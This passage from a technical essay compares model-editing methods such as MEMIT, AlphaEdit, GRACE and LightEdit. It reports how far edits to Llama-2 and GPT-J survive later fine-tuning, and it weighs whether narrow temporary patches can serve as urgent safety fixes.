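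Fine-tuning weakened most edits, but by very different amounts. After 1,000 zsRE edits to Llama-2 with AlphaEdit, LoRA training reduced edit success from 93.2% to 50.5%. Full fine-tuning after 100 MEMIT edits reduced it from 86.0% to 22.7% on Llama-2, but only from 99.1% to 98.0% on GPT-J. When an edit disappeared, the old answer did not always return. In one case, the original answer was Paris, the edit changed it to Philadelphia, and the fine-tuned model answered London.

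Cheng and colleagues also counted how many successful edits later failed, and found up to 25% on GPT-J. These counts are hard to reconcile with the average scores. For 10,000 CounterFact edits made with MEMIT, 22% of successful edits failed after LoRA training, yet average success fell by less than five points from 99.1%. They suggest that other edits began to work and made up the difference, but fewer than 1% had failed before the training, which is too few to do so. The averages are probably more reliable than the counts.

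*Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) found that edits made to GPT-2 XL with ROME and MEMIT survived further training less well than facts from the model's original training.

Neither study tested a gated patch. A developer could freeze the patch's own weights, but that may not be enough to preserve the edit. When Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned only the layers that AlphaEdit had *not* changed, success on 1,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-2 still fell from 100% to 60.3%. With GRACE, fine-tuning the layers before the patch would move the vectors that its gate compares with the stored keys, and fine-tuning the layers after it could turn the same stored value into a different answer. A developer would need to re-test every patch after fine-tuning the model, and probably rebuild some.

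### The case for a narrow, temporary patch

One reply is that a patch doesn't have to deliver the whole edit. Hartvigsen and colleagues present GRACE as a way to make "spot-fixes" between larger rounds of retraining, for example when a model produces hate speech or an important fact changes. A developer can later detach the codebook, leaving the original model intact. If the patch doesn't activate, the model is no worse than before, whereas a failed round of fine-tuning can damage thousands of other answers.

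This is a good argument when the developer controls the input. A company might use a model to fill in a fixed form, so that the faulty question always arrives in the same wording and template. The developer could then make the edit inside that template, so that the stored vector matches what the model receives in use. The Mirage study used bare questions for the edits and added an instruction for the tests, so its results don't rule out GRACE working well in such a system.

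The argument is much weaker for a public chatbot. Urgent fixes often concern harmful answers, and users will ask for those in many wordings and at different points in a conversation. Some will rephrase a request until they get the old answer. A patch that stops working when someone adds "Please answer the question:" is not even a temporary fix there, however easy it is to withdraw.

A temporary patch can also be broad. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) proposes a short trained prefix that a vendor adds to a model's input to improve its safety until the next full release. Training teaches the patched model to imitate a safer model's responses, then to prefer better responses over worse ones. The vendor can remove the prefix as easily as it could remove a GRACE codebook. But the prefix has no gate to prevent it from affecting unrelated inputs, so a developer would have to test its effect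 on ordinary requests, just as after fine-tuning.

Text-based patches such as LightEdit seem to suit urgent factual corrections better than stored answers do. A developer can add or delete a sentence within seconds, and the model can apply an added sentence to reworded questions and to at least some of the correction's consequences. The main risk is again that the gate misidentifies which questions a correction applies to.
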